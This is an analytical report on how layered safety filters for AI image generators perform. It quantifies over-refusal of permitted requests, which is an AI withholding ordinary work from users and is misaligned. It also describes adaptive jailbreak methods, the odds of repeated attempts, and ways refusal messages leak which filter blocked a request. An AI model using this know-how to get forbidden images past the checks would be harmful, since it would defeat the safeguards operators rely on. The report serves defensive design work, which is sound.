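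A false alarm can also do more to the user than block one picture. When ChatGPT's new warnings interrupt what looks like an attempt to find abusive material, OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, Newsroom America reports. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. OpenAI can reasonably refuse a picture on weaker evidence than it would need to report a user.

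### What an extra layer cost in 2025

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers the image generator released in March of that year. Dedicated safety tools blocked prompts and finished images, and the chat model could also refuse to start the generator. OpenAI tested the system with and without the chat model's refusals. It reported one score for avoiding output that violates its policies and another for avoiding over-refusal, which means refusing requests that the policies allow. A perfect score on either is 1.

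| Test set | Safe outcome: without refusals | Safe outcome: with refusals | Avoiding over-refusal: without refusals | Avoiding over-refusal: with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human testers | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Generated automatically | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the automatically generated conversations, the extra layer reduced unsafe outcomes from 3.1% to 2.5% but raised over-refusals from 10.1% to 17.0%. On the human testers' conversations, the extra layer prevented more violations, but over-refusals more than doubled, from 5.9% to 14.4%.

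The extra layer had much less effect on the real-world scenarios than on the first two sets. Over-refusals rose only from 0.4% to 0.7%, and unsafe outcomes fell only from 7.1% to 6.8%. The first two sets tested the limits of OpenAI's policies, where allowed and prohibited requests look much alike. Most ordinary requests are far from those limits, so an extra layer has fewer chances to get them wrong.

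OpenAI doesn't say whether both scores covered the same conversations. If they did, dividing one change by the other shows that the chat model wrongly refused 11 or 12 requests for each violation it prevented in the automatic test, about five in the human test and one in the real-world test. The real-world ratio is also very rough, because each of its changes is only 0.003 and the scores are rounded to three decimals.

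OpenAI describes the real-world set as representative of production but drew its examples from across the safety categories, so it isn't a simple sample of traffic either. It would be surprising if 7% of all ordinary requests led to a violating picture, so either the set contains unusually many risky prompts or the safe-outcome score covers only requests the system should refuse.

The extra refusals were also spread unevenly across topics. Among the 364 human-written conversations about erotic content, the chat model's refusals raised the safe-outcome score from 0.971 to 0.979 and lowered the over-refusal score from 0.912 to 0.884. That drop is about a third of the drop for the whole human-written set, so most of the new over-refusals must have come from other topics. An operator with similar results could keep the extra layer for erotic content and relax it elsewhere.

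OpenAI deliberately biased one of the input-image checks towards false blocks by tuning it to label borderline cases as children. At launch, users could not edit uploaded photographs of children, so this classifier sorted uploads into those with a photorealistic child, those with a photorealistic adult and those with neither. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, it found 97% of the 1,113 photorealistic children, but only 80% of its child labels were correct, which means roughly 270 were wrong. It recognised just under 78% of the photorealistic adults, so some adults who looked young would have been unable to edit pictures of themselves.

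The 80% figure also depends on the high share of children in the test. If only 5% of uploads showed a photorealistic child and the classifier made errors at the same rates, about a third of its "child" labels would be correct. OpenAI made the restriction cautious on purpose and said it would consider allowing such edits later.

OpenAI has since replaced this generator and changed its safety models, so the 2025 scores do not apply to its current services. They remain useful because they compare the same system with and without one layer, on both acceptable and violating requests.

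### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Over-refusal also occurred at companies other than OpenAI. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,600 harmless prompts that image generators were likely to refuse, in nine categories such as privacy, violence and self-harm. One prompt was for an illustrated tutorial on destroying buildings with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. DALL·E 3 and FLUX1.1-Pro refused it, while Google's Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 accepted it.

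The researchers had a language model write the prompts and remove any that were harmful, then checked samples by hand. In every category, people agreed with the model on more than 92% of the sampled prompts it had called harmless. The researchers also kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused. The refusal rates therefore measure how systems handle requests that sound suspicious, and would greatly overestimate refusals in everyday use.

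Cheng and colleagues then wrote harmful counterparts to most of the prompts in a smaller test set and compared how the systems handled both. Systems that responded more safely to harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean the rankings matched exactly). Stricter thresholds can make a system safer but block more harmless prompts, while a filter that interprets requests more accurately can improve safety without blocking more of them. A comparison of five products can't separate these effects, so it doesn't prove that safety always requires refusing this many harmless prompts.

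DALL·E 3 gives clearer evidence because the researchers tested it both through the API, the interface for developers, and through ChatGPT. It refused 7.5% of the harmless prompts about individual privacy through the API and 88% through ChatGPT. For prompts about the privacy of public figures and organisations, the rates were 22% and 91%. The generator was the same, so most of the gap probably came from the chat model and any other checks around it, although the researchers could not see what those were.

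The API is sometimes the stricter route. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user of the newer gpt-image-2 complained that the API kept blocking pictures that ChatGPT would make. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but the error message in the post showed that the output check had blocked the picture as sexual content. OpenAI evidently records which layer makes each block, so it could sample those blocks and estimate how many are mistakes at each stage.

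Stable Diffusion 3.5 ran with only an image safety checker and refused almost none of the harmless prompts in *OVERT*. A checker that examines the finished picture has an advantage because a frightening phrase often leads to an innocent image. GPT-4o showed the same pattern in tests by Jin and colleagues, where it blocked far more harmless prompts than harmless pictures. But a weak checker can also produce low refusal rates, so they are encouraging only when the same checker catches a good share of violations.

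### The missing half of the newer results

Neither the Images 2.0 card nor the Images 2.5 card gives an over-refusal rate. The main score for Images 2.0, 99.1% "safe output" in standard mode, could rise with over-refusal. A picture counts as safe if the grader found no violation or if either layer caught it, so a system that blocked every request would score 100%.

The grader judged 2,427 of the pictures OpenAI made in standard mode acceptable, but OpenAI does not report in the card how many of them the two layers would have blocked. That number would be informative, though it would not be a true over-refusal rate, because the prompts asked for violations and refusing such a request is not a mistake even if the resulting picture is mild. In its test of Images 2.5, OpenAI counts safe pictures and blocked requests separately, which is more useful, but it again uses only prompts written to produce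 violations.

The benefit of the prompt layer in Images 2.0 is therefore much better documented than how often it blocks acceptable requests. In standard mode, it stopped 60 violations that the image layer had missed, or 8.8% of the 685. If one request in 1,000 were violating and the prompt layer wrongly blocked 0.1% of acceptable requests that the image layer would have passed, it would refuse about 11 acceptable requests for each extra violation it stopped. If it wrongly blocked 1%, it would refuse about 114. OpenAI would need to test the layers on acceptable requests, as it did in 2025, to show which rate is closer to the actual one.

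## How much protection is left when the attacker adapts to both filters?

In OpenAI's standard-mode test of Images 2.0, 27 of the 685 violating pictures (3.9%) got past both safety layers. That rate is a fair guide to what to expect when other people send similar prompts, but not when an attacker searches for more prompts like those 27.

OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts for that test. An attacker who drew from them at random would need about 115 attempts, on average, to find one of the 27. The attacker could then reuse that prompt or change it slightly. It might not work every time, because each picture starts from fresh noise, but the odds would be far better than 1 in 115.

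### How selection defeats independence

Let a(x) be the chance that the prompt filter misses request x, and b(x) the chance that the image checker misses the picture it produces. If the two filters' errors on any given request are independent, the request gets past both with probability a(x) × b(x). A test on a fixed set of prompts measures the average of this product over those prompts. An adaptive attacker's success rate is closer to the largest value of the product the attacker can find.

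The average bypass rate across requests is a poor guide to the highest rate for any single request. Suppose each filter always misses one-fifth of violating requests and always catches the rest, and the two sets of missed requests overlap only by chance. Then 4% of violating requests get past both filters, as the independence formula predicts. But these requests get through every time, so an attacker who finds one can succeed on every later attempt by sending it again. Both filters can therefore fail on everything this attacker sends, even if their failures are independent across ordinary misuse.

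Some protection remains when evading one filter makes the other harder to evade or keeps the attacker from getting the intended picture. In the test by Jin and colleagues, most of the pictures that Perception-guided Jailbreak got past both checks were harmless. Image editing weakens this protection because the attacker controls the text and the uploaded picture separately. MMA-Diffusion used the text against the prompt filter and the picture against the safety checker, and adding the prompt filter lowered its success rate by only about three percentage points.

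### Why MMA-Diffusion did worse on Runway

In tests by Yan and colleagues, MMA-Diffusion succeeded 84% of the time against Stable Diffusion's checker, but only about 8–12% of the time against Runway's two checks. The rate may have been lower because Runway kept the right details secret, used stronger filters or gave the attacker too little feedback.

The evidence is most direct for the protection that comes from hiding models from the attacker. MMA-Diffusion's image alterations succeeded only 23% of the time against MHSC and 16% against Q16, even on the generator they were built for.

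Hiding the generator can matter as much as hiding the checker. In a separate test of their own attack, Yan and colleagues kept Stable Diffusion's checker in place throughout. The attack succeeded in 13% of cases when it did not account for the small changes the generator makes to the background, and in 95% when it did. An attacker who knows the checker perfectly can still fail by misjudging how the generator will change the picture.

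An ordinary text filter and an unfamiliar image checker could account for the low rate on Runway. In tests by Qi and colleagues, commercial text filters let through 13% to 30% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts. If Runway's filter was similar, and the altered pictures got past its checker as often as they got past MHSC and Q16, about 2% to 7% of cases would have succeeded. The actual rate was slightly higher, but this estimate is rough because it combines results from different tests. U3-Attack also got past the same service in about a third of cases.

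The comparison can't show how much limited feedback helped, because it tested attacks prepared in advance. An attacker who revised them after each refusal might have done better.

Keeping models hidden may also offer less protection as attacks improve. In *Mirage*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got harmful pictures past three differently designed image checkers without access to their internals. The checkers guarded open generators, so the result doesn't give a success rate for commercial services, but it weakens the assumption that an attacker must know which checker a service uses.

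### Ten attempts at 4%

An attacker who makes n independent attempts, each with probability p of success, fails every time with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

On Midjourney, 3.96% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts for adult content succeeded in the 2023 test. At that rate, the chance of at least one success would be 33% after ten independent attempts, just over 50% after 18, and 98% after 100.

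Pictures from the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so repeating a request adds less than it would if they were independent. In Yan and colleagues' tests of U3-Attack against MHSC, a single picture succeeded 33% of the time on average. At that rate, at least one of four independent pictures would succeed in 80% of cases, but the actual figure was 54%. All four succeeded in 15% of cases, compared with about 1% under independence.

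Learning has the opposite effect, because p rises as the attacker finds out what works. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to obtain forbidden pictures from recent OpenAI and Google image models. The researchers, from the company White Circle, first made 2,500 image requests to each model to look for weaknesses, then 1,500 more using what they had found. The table gives the share of prompts for which human reviewers confirmed explicit nudity in at least one of three pictures.

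| Model | While searching | Using the findings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's DALL·E 3 | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| Google's Nano Banana 2 | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, default moderation | 1.5% | 3.3% |

The success rate rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6. At the higher rates, ten independent prompts would give a 28% chance of at least one success on GPT-Image-2 and 76% on DALL·E 3. GPT-Image-2 was the hardest of the three models to attack and DALL·E 3, the oldest, was the easiest, although Kern (2026) reported in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* that newer models may be even more vulnerable to requests for nude pictures.

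GPT-Image-2 did worse on other forbidden content. The attacker's estimated success rates were 7% for suicide, 11% for self-injury, 19% for graphic violence and 31% for hateful content. These figures are less certain because they come mainly from an automatic judge, corrected for its error rate on a human-labelled sample. People also agreed less often about what counted as a violation in these categories.

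### Limits on attempts

Limiting the number of attempts lowers an attacker's overall chance of success. If a service suspends an account after three blocked requests, an attacker with a 3.96% chance per attempt has an 11% chance of success before suspension. With six accounts, the attacker gets 18 attempts and the chance rises to 52%. A limit therefore works only if new accounts are hard to get, for instance because each needs a payment method or a verified identity.

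A stricter filter can also prevent the attacker from learning. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested three versions of earlier methods that train an attack model on its own successes. Against a lenient filter, the three versions succeeded on 2.9%, 8.3% and 13% of pictures. When the researchers made the filter stricter without changing the generator, all three rates fell to zero. Retraining against the strict filter didn't help, because there were almost no successes to learn from. The researchers' own search method still got past the strict filter for roughly 3% of prompts, as counted by an automatic judge.

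That search needed thousands of requests. If a service had blocked half of the 2,500 requests in the first stage and suspended each account after three blocks, the attacker would have used up more than 400 accounts. An attacker who can run the same search on an open model avoids losing these accounts and sends the service only the finished attempt.

Strict limits also harm innocent users. Someone who makes 100 acceptable requests on a service with a 1% false-block rate has about an 8% chance of being blocked at least three times, if the errors are independent. A designer whose job often involves borderline pictures would reach the limit sooner. Operators can reduce this harm by counting only high-confidence blocks, or by slowing an account down before suspending it.

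### What a refusal gives away

A refusal can reveal which filter the attacker should work on next. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of an attacker's attempts, independently. If the attacker learns only that a request failed, getting past both filters at once takes 10,000 attempts on average. If the service reveals which filter blocked each request, the attacker can get past the first, keep that part of the request, and then work on the second, which takes about 200 attempts in total. This works only if the attacker can change what one filter examines without disturbing what got past the other, which editing makes easier.

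McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found in *STACK* that staged attacks could defeat layered safeguards on a language model. The strongest existing attack they tried had a 0% success rate on a set of clearly harmful requests. A staged attack reached 71% when the attacker could tell which layer had blocked each request. A version prepared on a stand-in system reached 33%.

The gap between 71% and 33% can't be attributed solely to what the refusals revealed, because the two versions also differed in other ways. To save time, McKenzie and colleagues chose the best candidates for the second version by testing them on the target's individual safeguards, which a real outsider could not do. They also gave the defences an advantage by setting them to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most services could tolerate. The tests involved text only, so neither rate applies directly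 to image generators.

Image services can also leak which filter blocked a request, as the gpt-image-2 error message on OpenAI's forum did. Timing can reveal this even when the message doesn't. An immediate refusal probably came from the prompt filter, while one that comes after the usual wait for an image probably came from the image checker.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike and running every stage even after one has flagged the request. For an image service, the second measure means generating a picture for every blocked prompt, so filtering prompts first would no longer save computing power. Delaying the refusal for as long as a picture normally takes would use less computing power, but innocent users would wait longer to learn that their request was refused.

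Vague refusals also hurt honest users. A nurse whose breast cancer leaflet triggers a filter needs to know what went wrong, and a developer needs to know whether to change the prompt or appeal. If the message is only "request failed", honest users will try again and start to look like attackers in the logs. A reasonable compromise is to name the rule but not the layer, since naming the rule helps an attacker a little but helps the nurse much more. The message can also include a reference number that lets support staff look up the rest.

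This secrecy gives little protection if the attacker can test the filter elsewhere. If a small service filters prompts with OpenAI's free moderation model, an attacker can try wordings on that model directly without triggering a block on the service. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to expose their safeguards, or closely related ones, through public moderation tools or open releases.

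### The case for many layers

Repetition favours the attacker, but each extra independent filter makes success much rarer. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, analysed this contest for computer networks. If n defences each fail with probability p, and N attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

When this chance is small, it is roughly N × pⁿ. It grows in proportion to the number of attempts but falls exponentially with the number of defences, so with p = 20%, each added defence offsets a fivefold increase in attempts. The table applies the formula to image filters and also shows the false blocks that result if each filter wrongly stops 1% of acceptable requests, again independently.

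| Filters | Chance that one attempt beats all | At least one success in 100 attempts | At least one success in 10,000 attempts | Acceptable requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 98% | nearly 100% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 15% | nearly 100% | 3.9% |
| 6 | 0.0064% | 0.6% | 47% | 5.9% |
| 8 | 0.00026% | 0.03% | 2.5% | 7.7% |

Two mediocre filters can't withstand 100 varied attempts, but eight can, at the cost of blocking one acceptable request in 13.

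This advantage mostly disappears if attackers learn. Lohn also considers attackers who work on one defence until it fails and can then beat it every time. Each defence only delays such an attacker, who fails n(1 − p)/p times on average, where n is the number of defences and p is the chance that an attempt beats any one of them. Against eight filters that each fail 20% of the time, this attacker would fail 32 times on average. Someone who had to beat all eight at once would need about 390,000 attempts.

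In Lohn's analysis, defenders can still stop attackers by detecting them during the delay that the defences create. In one example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences. Each defence takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of detecting each attempt. Lohn puts the chance that any attacker gets through all 15 undetected below 5%.

That result is too optimistic, because the formula gives every attacker the average number of failures. Under Lohn's own assumptions the number varies, and lucky attackers get through quickly. If u is the chance that a failed attempt goes undetected, then

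chance of beating one defence undetected = p / (1 − (1 − p)u)

In the example, this is 51%, compared with 38% using the average. Over 15 defences, these rates compound to give each attacker odds of an undetected breach of about 1 in 22,000 instead of 1 in 2.2 million. At the higher odds, the chance of at least one undetected breach among 100,000 attackers is about 99%.

Detection remains valuable, especially for services with few layers. If each of two filters lets through 5% of attempts and the operator recognises 5% of blocked attempts as attacks, an attacker who learns from each attempt gets past both filters undetected 26% of the time. If the operator recognises half of the blocked attempts, the figure falls to 0.9%. An image service has plenty of evidence because it records every blocked request, but it is hard to tell an attacker's blocked requests from those of legitimate users such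 as the nurse.

### How well the assumptions fit image services

Lohn's first formula holds only if the defences fail independently, and an adaptive attacker breaks that assumption. The attempts must also differ from one another. A thousand people pasting the same prompt are closer to one attempt than to a thousand, because if the prompt works, nearly all of them succeed.

In the learning model, attackers don't share what they find, since defenders might be listening. But people who misuse image generators do share their findings. Users of a Reddit forum traded tips on getting past safeguards until Reddit banned the forum, according to Shopifreaks' *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (2025). Findings can also carry over between companies. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that a prompt that produced graphic sexual and violent pictures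 on ChatGPT also worked on Grok. Mindgard, the security company that tested the prompt, had adapted it from one already spreading online. Malwarebytes notes that neither OpenAI's text classifiers nor the model that checks finished pictures stopped the prompt.

Public sharing gives defenders a chance to find and fix the weakness. Lohn assumes that they repair every broken defence after detecting an attack, but Mindgard's experience suggests that repairs can be slow and narrow. According to bdnews24 (2026), Mindgard's researchers alerted OpenAI in May 2026 and received only an automated reply. They believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the block. OpenAI took further action after the BBC contacted it. Mindgard had also found a way to put real people's faces on nude pictures. After OpenAI said it had fixed this, another method still worked, according to Capital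 FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. These are a security company's accounts of its own successes, and they don't show how many repairs held.

A repair prompted by one attacker also stops everyone else who relied on the same weakness, an advantage for defenders that Lohn's model leaves out. For an image service, this could matter as much as sharing does, if the repair covers the weakness and not just the reported wording.

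The model also counts a single breach as defeat. That makes sense for a network whose secrets an intruder can steal once, but a large image service will almost certainly let some violating pictures through, and each one does separate harm. How many get through therefore matters more than whether any do. If people who don't adapt make a million attempts, cutting the success rate from 4% to 0.8% prevents 32,000 violating pictures, even if a determined attacker still gets through.

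## Which designs make the filters less likely to fail together?

An adaptive attacker can find requests that two filters both miss, even if the filters' mistakes are unrelated in ordinary use. A new layer makes this harder if it uses information that the existing layers lack, because the attacker then has to account for that information too. A layer that rechecks the same text or pixels adds less. A good test result is much stronger evidence if the testers designed an attack to target the new layer. Few of the designs below have been tested this way.

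### Judging the whole edit at once

A check that receives both the text and the uploaded picture has more information than a prompt filter or an input-image check. Ye and colleagues measured how much this helps by giving several defences the same harmful edits in two forms. In one, the uploaded picture contained the whole instruction in writing. In the other, the text and a wordless cue in the picture each carried part of the request.

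A defence that relied on extracting text from the picture rejected 78.2% of the written instructions but only 4.1% of the split ones. A guard model that received both the picture and the text rejected 70.0% of the written instructions and still rejected 65.0% of the split ones. Ye and colleagues' own method, which reconstructs the whole edit before judging it, rejected 96.0% of the written instructions and 93.1% of the split ones.

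But that method also rejected nearly everything else. The table compares how it treated 100 harmless edits in the same split form with the results of Hou and colleagues' earlier method, in which the editing model assesses whether the result would be safe.

| Method and criterion | Harmful edits rejected | Harmless edits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues' method, strict | 68.4% | 56% |
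| Reconstructing the edit, strict | 93.1% | 89% |
| Hou and colleagues' method, relaxed | 48.7% | 45% |
| Reconstructing the edit, relaxed | 66.8% | 40% |

Under the strict criterion, reconstructing the edit did little better than randomly rejecting nine in ten requests. The relaxed criterion separated harmful from harmless edits more clearly, but it still let through a third of the harmful ones. Few public services could accept either rate of false blocks. The harmless edits were unusual, though, and a plainly typed request to brighten the sky should be easier to judge.

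Yang and colleagues, in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, give a better idea of how often the filters wrongly block ordinary users. When they requested harmless edits to 200 everyday photographs, Gemini blocked 3.6% of the requests and GPT Image 1 mini blocked 0.7%. The rates were higher for safe pictures that touched on a sensitive subject, at about 10.9% and 7.0%. The paper gives 14.0% and 11.5% for this comparison, but those averages include edits to unsafe pictures.

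Ye and colleagues did not adapt their attack to mislead the reconstruction step, so the 93.1% is weak evidence about attackers who know about that step. If the same model also checks the finished picture, as in OpenAI's stack, one blind spot can let an attack past both checks. Using a separately developed checker for the finished picture would reduce this risk if it makes different mistakes.

### Checkers with different models and training data

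U3-Attack's alteration, built against Stable Diffusion's checker, succeeded against that checker in 98.4% of cases, but against MHSC in only 54.1% and Q16 in only 36.1%. All three checkers use CLIP, so one that doesn't might resist even better. Shi and colleagues tested two checkers that work differently: a classifier that scores the whole picture, and NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts region by region.

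Their attack tried to reproduce the content of 200 explicit or offensive pictures, with up to 20 tries for each. The table shows how often it got a picture past each checker.

| Generator | Stable Diffusion's checker | Whole-picture classifier | NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 80.0% | 18.5% | 43.5% |
| SDXL | 100% | 28.0% | 98.0% |
| Kandinsky 2.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The whole-picture classifier stopped most attempts on the two Stable Diffusion models but none on Kandinsky. The attack's success therefore depends on both the generator and the checker, so an operator who changes the generator has to retest the checker.

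Shi and colleagues tested each checker separately, so nobody knows how well the three would work together. A picture that passes all three must pass the whole-picture classifier, so on Stable Diffusion 1.5 the rate of passing all three should be no higher than about 18.5% for the same attack and number of tries, and it could be much lower. On Kandinsky, the separate results set no useful upper limit, although a picture altered to pass one checker might still fail another.

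Two checkers can also differ less in practice than their designs suggest, because a model that accepts pictures may have learned little from them. *SingGuard* (2026) reports tests of several safety models on pictures without text. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision had F1 scores of 0.0025 for weapons and 0.19 for violence (1 is perfect), so adding it as a second image checker would have done almost nothing to stop pictures of weapons. *SingGuard* attributes such failures to training mainly on text. Its own models, which were also trained on a balanced set of pictures, averaged between 0.90 and 0.91.

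Some filters complement each other because they cover different content. In *DiffGuard*, El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) trained a prompt filter on about 250,000 texts, including descriptions of violent scenes from film guides for parents. Stable Diffusion's checker covers only sexual content, so adding this filter would catch violent requests that the checker would miss. That helps against ordinary misuse, but someone who wants a violent picture still has only the prompt filter to evade, because a second filter gives another chance to catch a violation only if it covers the same content.

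The main objection to using several checkers is that their false blocks add up. An operator can limit this by running the second checker only when the first has low confidence in its result. That works for ordinary borderline pictures, but an adversarial perturbation can make the first checker pass a violating picture with high confidence, so the second never runs. To resist such attacks, the operator has to run the second checker on at least some of the pictures that the first passes with high confidence.

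### Checks inside the generator

A disguised prompt can mislead a text filter, but it must still make the generator draw the forbidden picture. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) therefore classifies the noise that the generator predicts while it works, which differs between harmful and harmless requests. *FlowGuard* (2026) converts the half-finished result into a rough picture and checks that, using a method meant to work across different generators.

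*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three parts. The first is a small classifier that reads the embedding the generator will use and grades the prompt for sexual content, gore and five protected cartoon characters. The system blocks the worst prompts, leaves harmless ones alone, and sends those in between to the second part, which changes the embedding.

To do so, the second part replaces one word at a time and encodes the prompt again, which gives an estimate of how much each word contributes to the forbidden meaning. It also computes a cleaned embedding for each word, without the component that points towards forbidden concepts, and mixes this with the original:

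new embedding = (1 − γ) × original + γ × cleaned

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and is highest for the words that seem most responsible. On five recent open generators, this step made 30% to 68% of unsafe pictures safe.

The third part checks the picture about halfway through generation. These generators learn to move from noise to a finished picture along a roughly straight path. If t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished picture, then

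current state = t × picture + (1 − t) × noise

At each step the generator predicts the direction of travel, v = picture − noise. Substituting this into the first equation gives an estimate of the finished picture:

estimated picture = current state + (1 − t) × v

A classifier examines the estimate and stops generation if it finds a violation. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 prompts to compare the whole system with a conventional combination of a prompt classifier and a checker for finished pictures. A request counted as safe if the system blocked it or returned a safe picture. A harmless request counted as disturbed if the system blocked it or changed the picture's meaning.

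| Generator | Safe: no checks | Safe: conventional stack | Safe: InGuard | Disturbed: conventional stack | Disturbed: InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 50.97% | 98.18% | 98.23% | 9.93% | 2.63% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.66% | 98.76% | 98.78% | 10.63% | 4.52% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.26% | 97.90% | 97.90% | 9.33% | 3.51% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 56.72% | 97.02% | 98.59% | 10.05% | 2.81% |
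| InternVL-U | 48.24% | 97.86% | 98.15% | 9.45% | 3.14% |

About half of the prompts produced safe pictures without any checks, which raises every safety rate in the table. Among the prompts that produced unsafe pictures, the conventional stack let through roughly 2% to 7% and InGuard roughly 2% to 4%. The two were almost equally safe except on FLUX.2. InGuard's clear advantage is that it interfered with far fewer harmless requests.

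Some of that advantage may come from the settings. Wang and colleagues tuned InGuard's blocking thresholds for each generator but used the same prompt thresholds for the conventional stack on every generator, so a better-tuned stack might have disturbed fewer requests. The disturbance rate also leaves out prompts that the benchmark labelled risky but that produced safe pictures. With those included, InGuard's prompt classifier flagged between 35% and 47% of the requests whose pictures would have been safe. InGuard usually responds to a flag by changing the embedding rather than blocking the request, but the user may still get a different picture from the one they asked for.

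InGuard's prompt classifier is new in that it judges the same representation that the generator acts on. The halfway check mostly saves computing power. It examines an estimate of the picture that an ordinary checker would examine later. It is slightly less accurate, but it skips at least half of the generation steps when it finds a violation. Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about either check, and they list resistance to adversarial rewording as future work.

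### Stopping a picture after a few steps

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, looked for an even earlier signal. At each step, many generators make one prediction with the prompt and another without it, then exaggerate the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. The researchers recorded the activity in one middle layer during both predictions and subtracted:

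difference = activity with the prompt − activity without it

This isolates the prompt's effect on the picture as it forms. For each of the layer's channels, which are the separate features it computes, the detector records the average difference and the typical size of the difference. It does this after steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, and a linear classifier turns the results into a risk score. Li and colleagues trained a classifier for each generator and each kind of content, using 144 examples of that content, 256 harmless examples and no attack prompts.

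Using step 5 alone, the method detected 88.4% of nudity cases at a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts. Li and colleagues set this threshold using the harmless test prompts, which allows a fair comparison between detectors but isn't possible in practice, because an operator has to choose the threshold beforehand. When they chose it beforehand, aiming to flag 7.5% of harmless prompts, step 5 alone flagged 15.9%. Combining all three steps reduced this to 4.2%, so a dependable decision has to wait until step 15. Stopping there still saved 61% to 72% of the time needed to generate a full image.

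The table compares the full detector with two others at the 5% threshold. Its figures are averages over collections of nudity and violence prompts. LatentGuard was the best on every generator of the three prompt filters tested, and the noise detector comes from *Seeing It Before It Happens*.

| Generator | LatentGuard | Noise detector | Li and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 40.3% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
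| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 40.3% | 87.1% | 94.8% |
| SDXL | 42.0% | 83.8% | 94.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 42.8% | 75.9% | 92.4% |
| Z-Image | 41.2% | 79.8% | 95.8% |

This is strong evidence that the generator's internal activity contains information that prompt filters miss. It is weaker evidence about future attacks, because all the unsafe prompts came from existing collections and nobody had designed them to mislead this detector.

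The detection rates also count prompts that fail to produce harmful pictures. On Z-Image, the detector caught 93% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts. But when Wang and colleagues ran prompts from that collection on Z-Image-Turbo, a faster version, only 11% produced sexual pictures. Blocking many of the prompts the detector caught may therefore have prevented no harm.

Even after training on 200 similar prompts, the detector flagged some harmless OVERT prompts that sound dangerous: 5.3% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Blocking 5% of harmless requests would be too much for most services. An operator could instead use an early alarm to send the finished picture to a slower, more accurate checker, which would lose the time savings but keep the new information. The detector also needs a generator that makes both predictions, which some fast models don't.

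The studies of InGuard and of Li and colleagues' detector tested only pictures generated from text, not altered uploads in an editing system. An alteration designed to evade the final checker might leave the generator's own signals intact, and a detector that reads those signals would then catch what the checker missed. But an attacker who knew about the detector would try to evade it too.

### Making the generator less likely to draw it

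Attacks are also harder if the generator tends not to draw forbidden content. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0 to turn harmful requests into safe ones. In OpenAI's tests, this mode produced violating pictures in 6.7% of attempts, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. But the filters missed a larger share of the violating pictures from thinking mode, so the two modes ended up about equally safe.

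If the filters had kept their standard-mode miss rate of 3.9%, only about 0.26% of attempts in thinking mode would have displayed a violating picture, rather than the actual 0.8%. An operator who multiplied the separate failure rates of the generator and the filters would therefore have expected about a third as many violating pictures as users could actually see.

Safe transformation also gives a user whose request only slightly breaks the rules a usable picture instead of a refusal. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) argues that it also gives attackers less feedback, since a refusal reveals where the boundary lies. This benefit is limited because attackers can still see that the picture isn't what they wanted, but losing the clear signal of a block makes an automated search harder.

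The main objection is that the system may change a legitimate request without telling the user. A medical illustrator who asks for an accurate wound and gets a clean bandage may not know whether the result is an error or a deliberate safety change. A short notice that the system has changed the picture would solve this, but it would also give attackers back some of the feedback.

Concept erasure reduces what the generator itself can draw. Yan and colleagues ran U3-Attack's altered prompts without filters on one unprotected and two concept-erased versions of Stable Diffusion. They made two pictures per prompt and averaged the results from three automatic graders.

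| Version | At least one unsafe picture | Both pictures unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 95.0% | 79.5% |
| Retrained to forget the concept | 30.8% | 6.5% |
| Steered away from it during generation | 44.1% | 14.9% |

Erasure removed half to two-thirds of the successes without checking prompts or images, so it can also help when a filter has already failed. But the prompts were not adapted to the erased versions. *MMA-Diffusion*'s prompts did almost as well, averaging 30.1% and 40.1%, which suggests that any good altered prompt can still produce much of the forbidden content after concept erasure.

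*Responsible Diffusion* describes an attack on image editing that gets past Safe Latent Diffusion, an erasure method, by altering the uploaded picture and leaving the prompt unchanged. It also describes a second version designed to anticipate further countermeasures. Erasure that works mainly on the meaning of the text may therefore protect an editing system less well than these text-only results suggest.

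Erasure can also damage harmless content that is close to the forbidden kind, a problem Wang and colleagues note in methods that retrain the generator. For example, removing nudity may make a model worse at drawing swimmers or classical statues. Operators can limit the damage by erasing only content that their customers have no legitimate need for, and using the filters for content whose acceptability depends on context.

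### Looking beyond the single request

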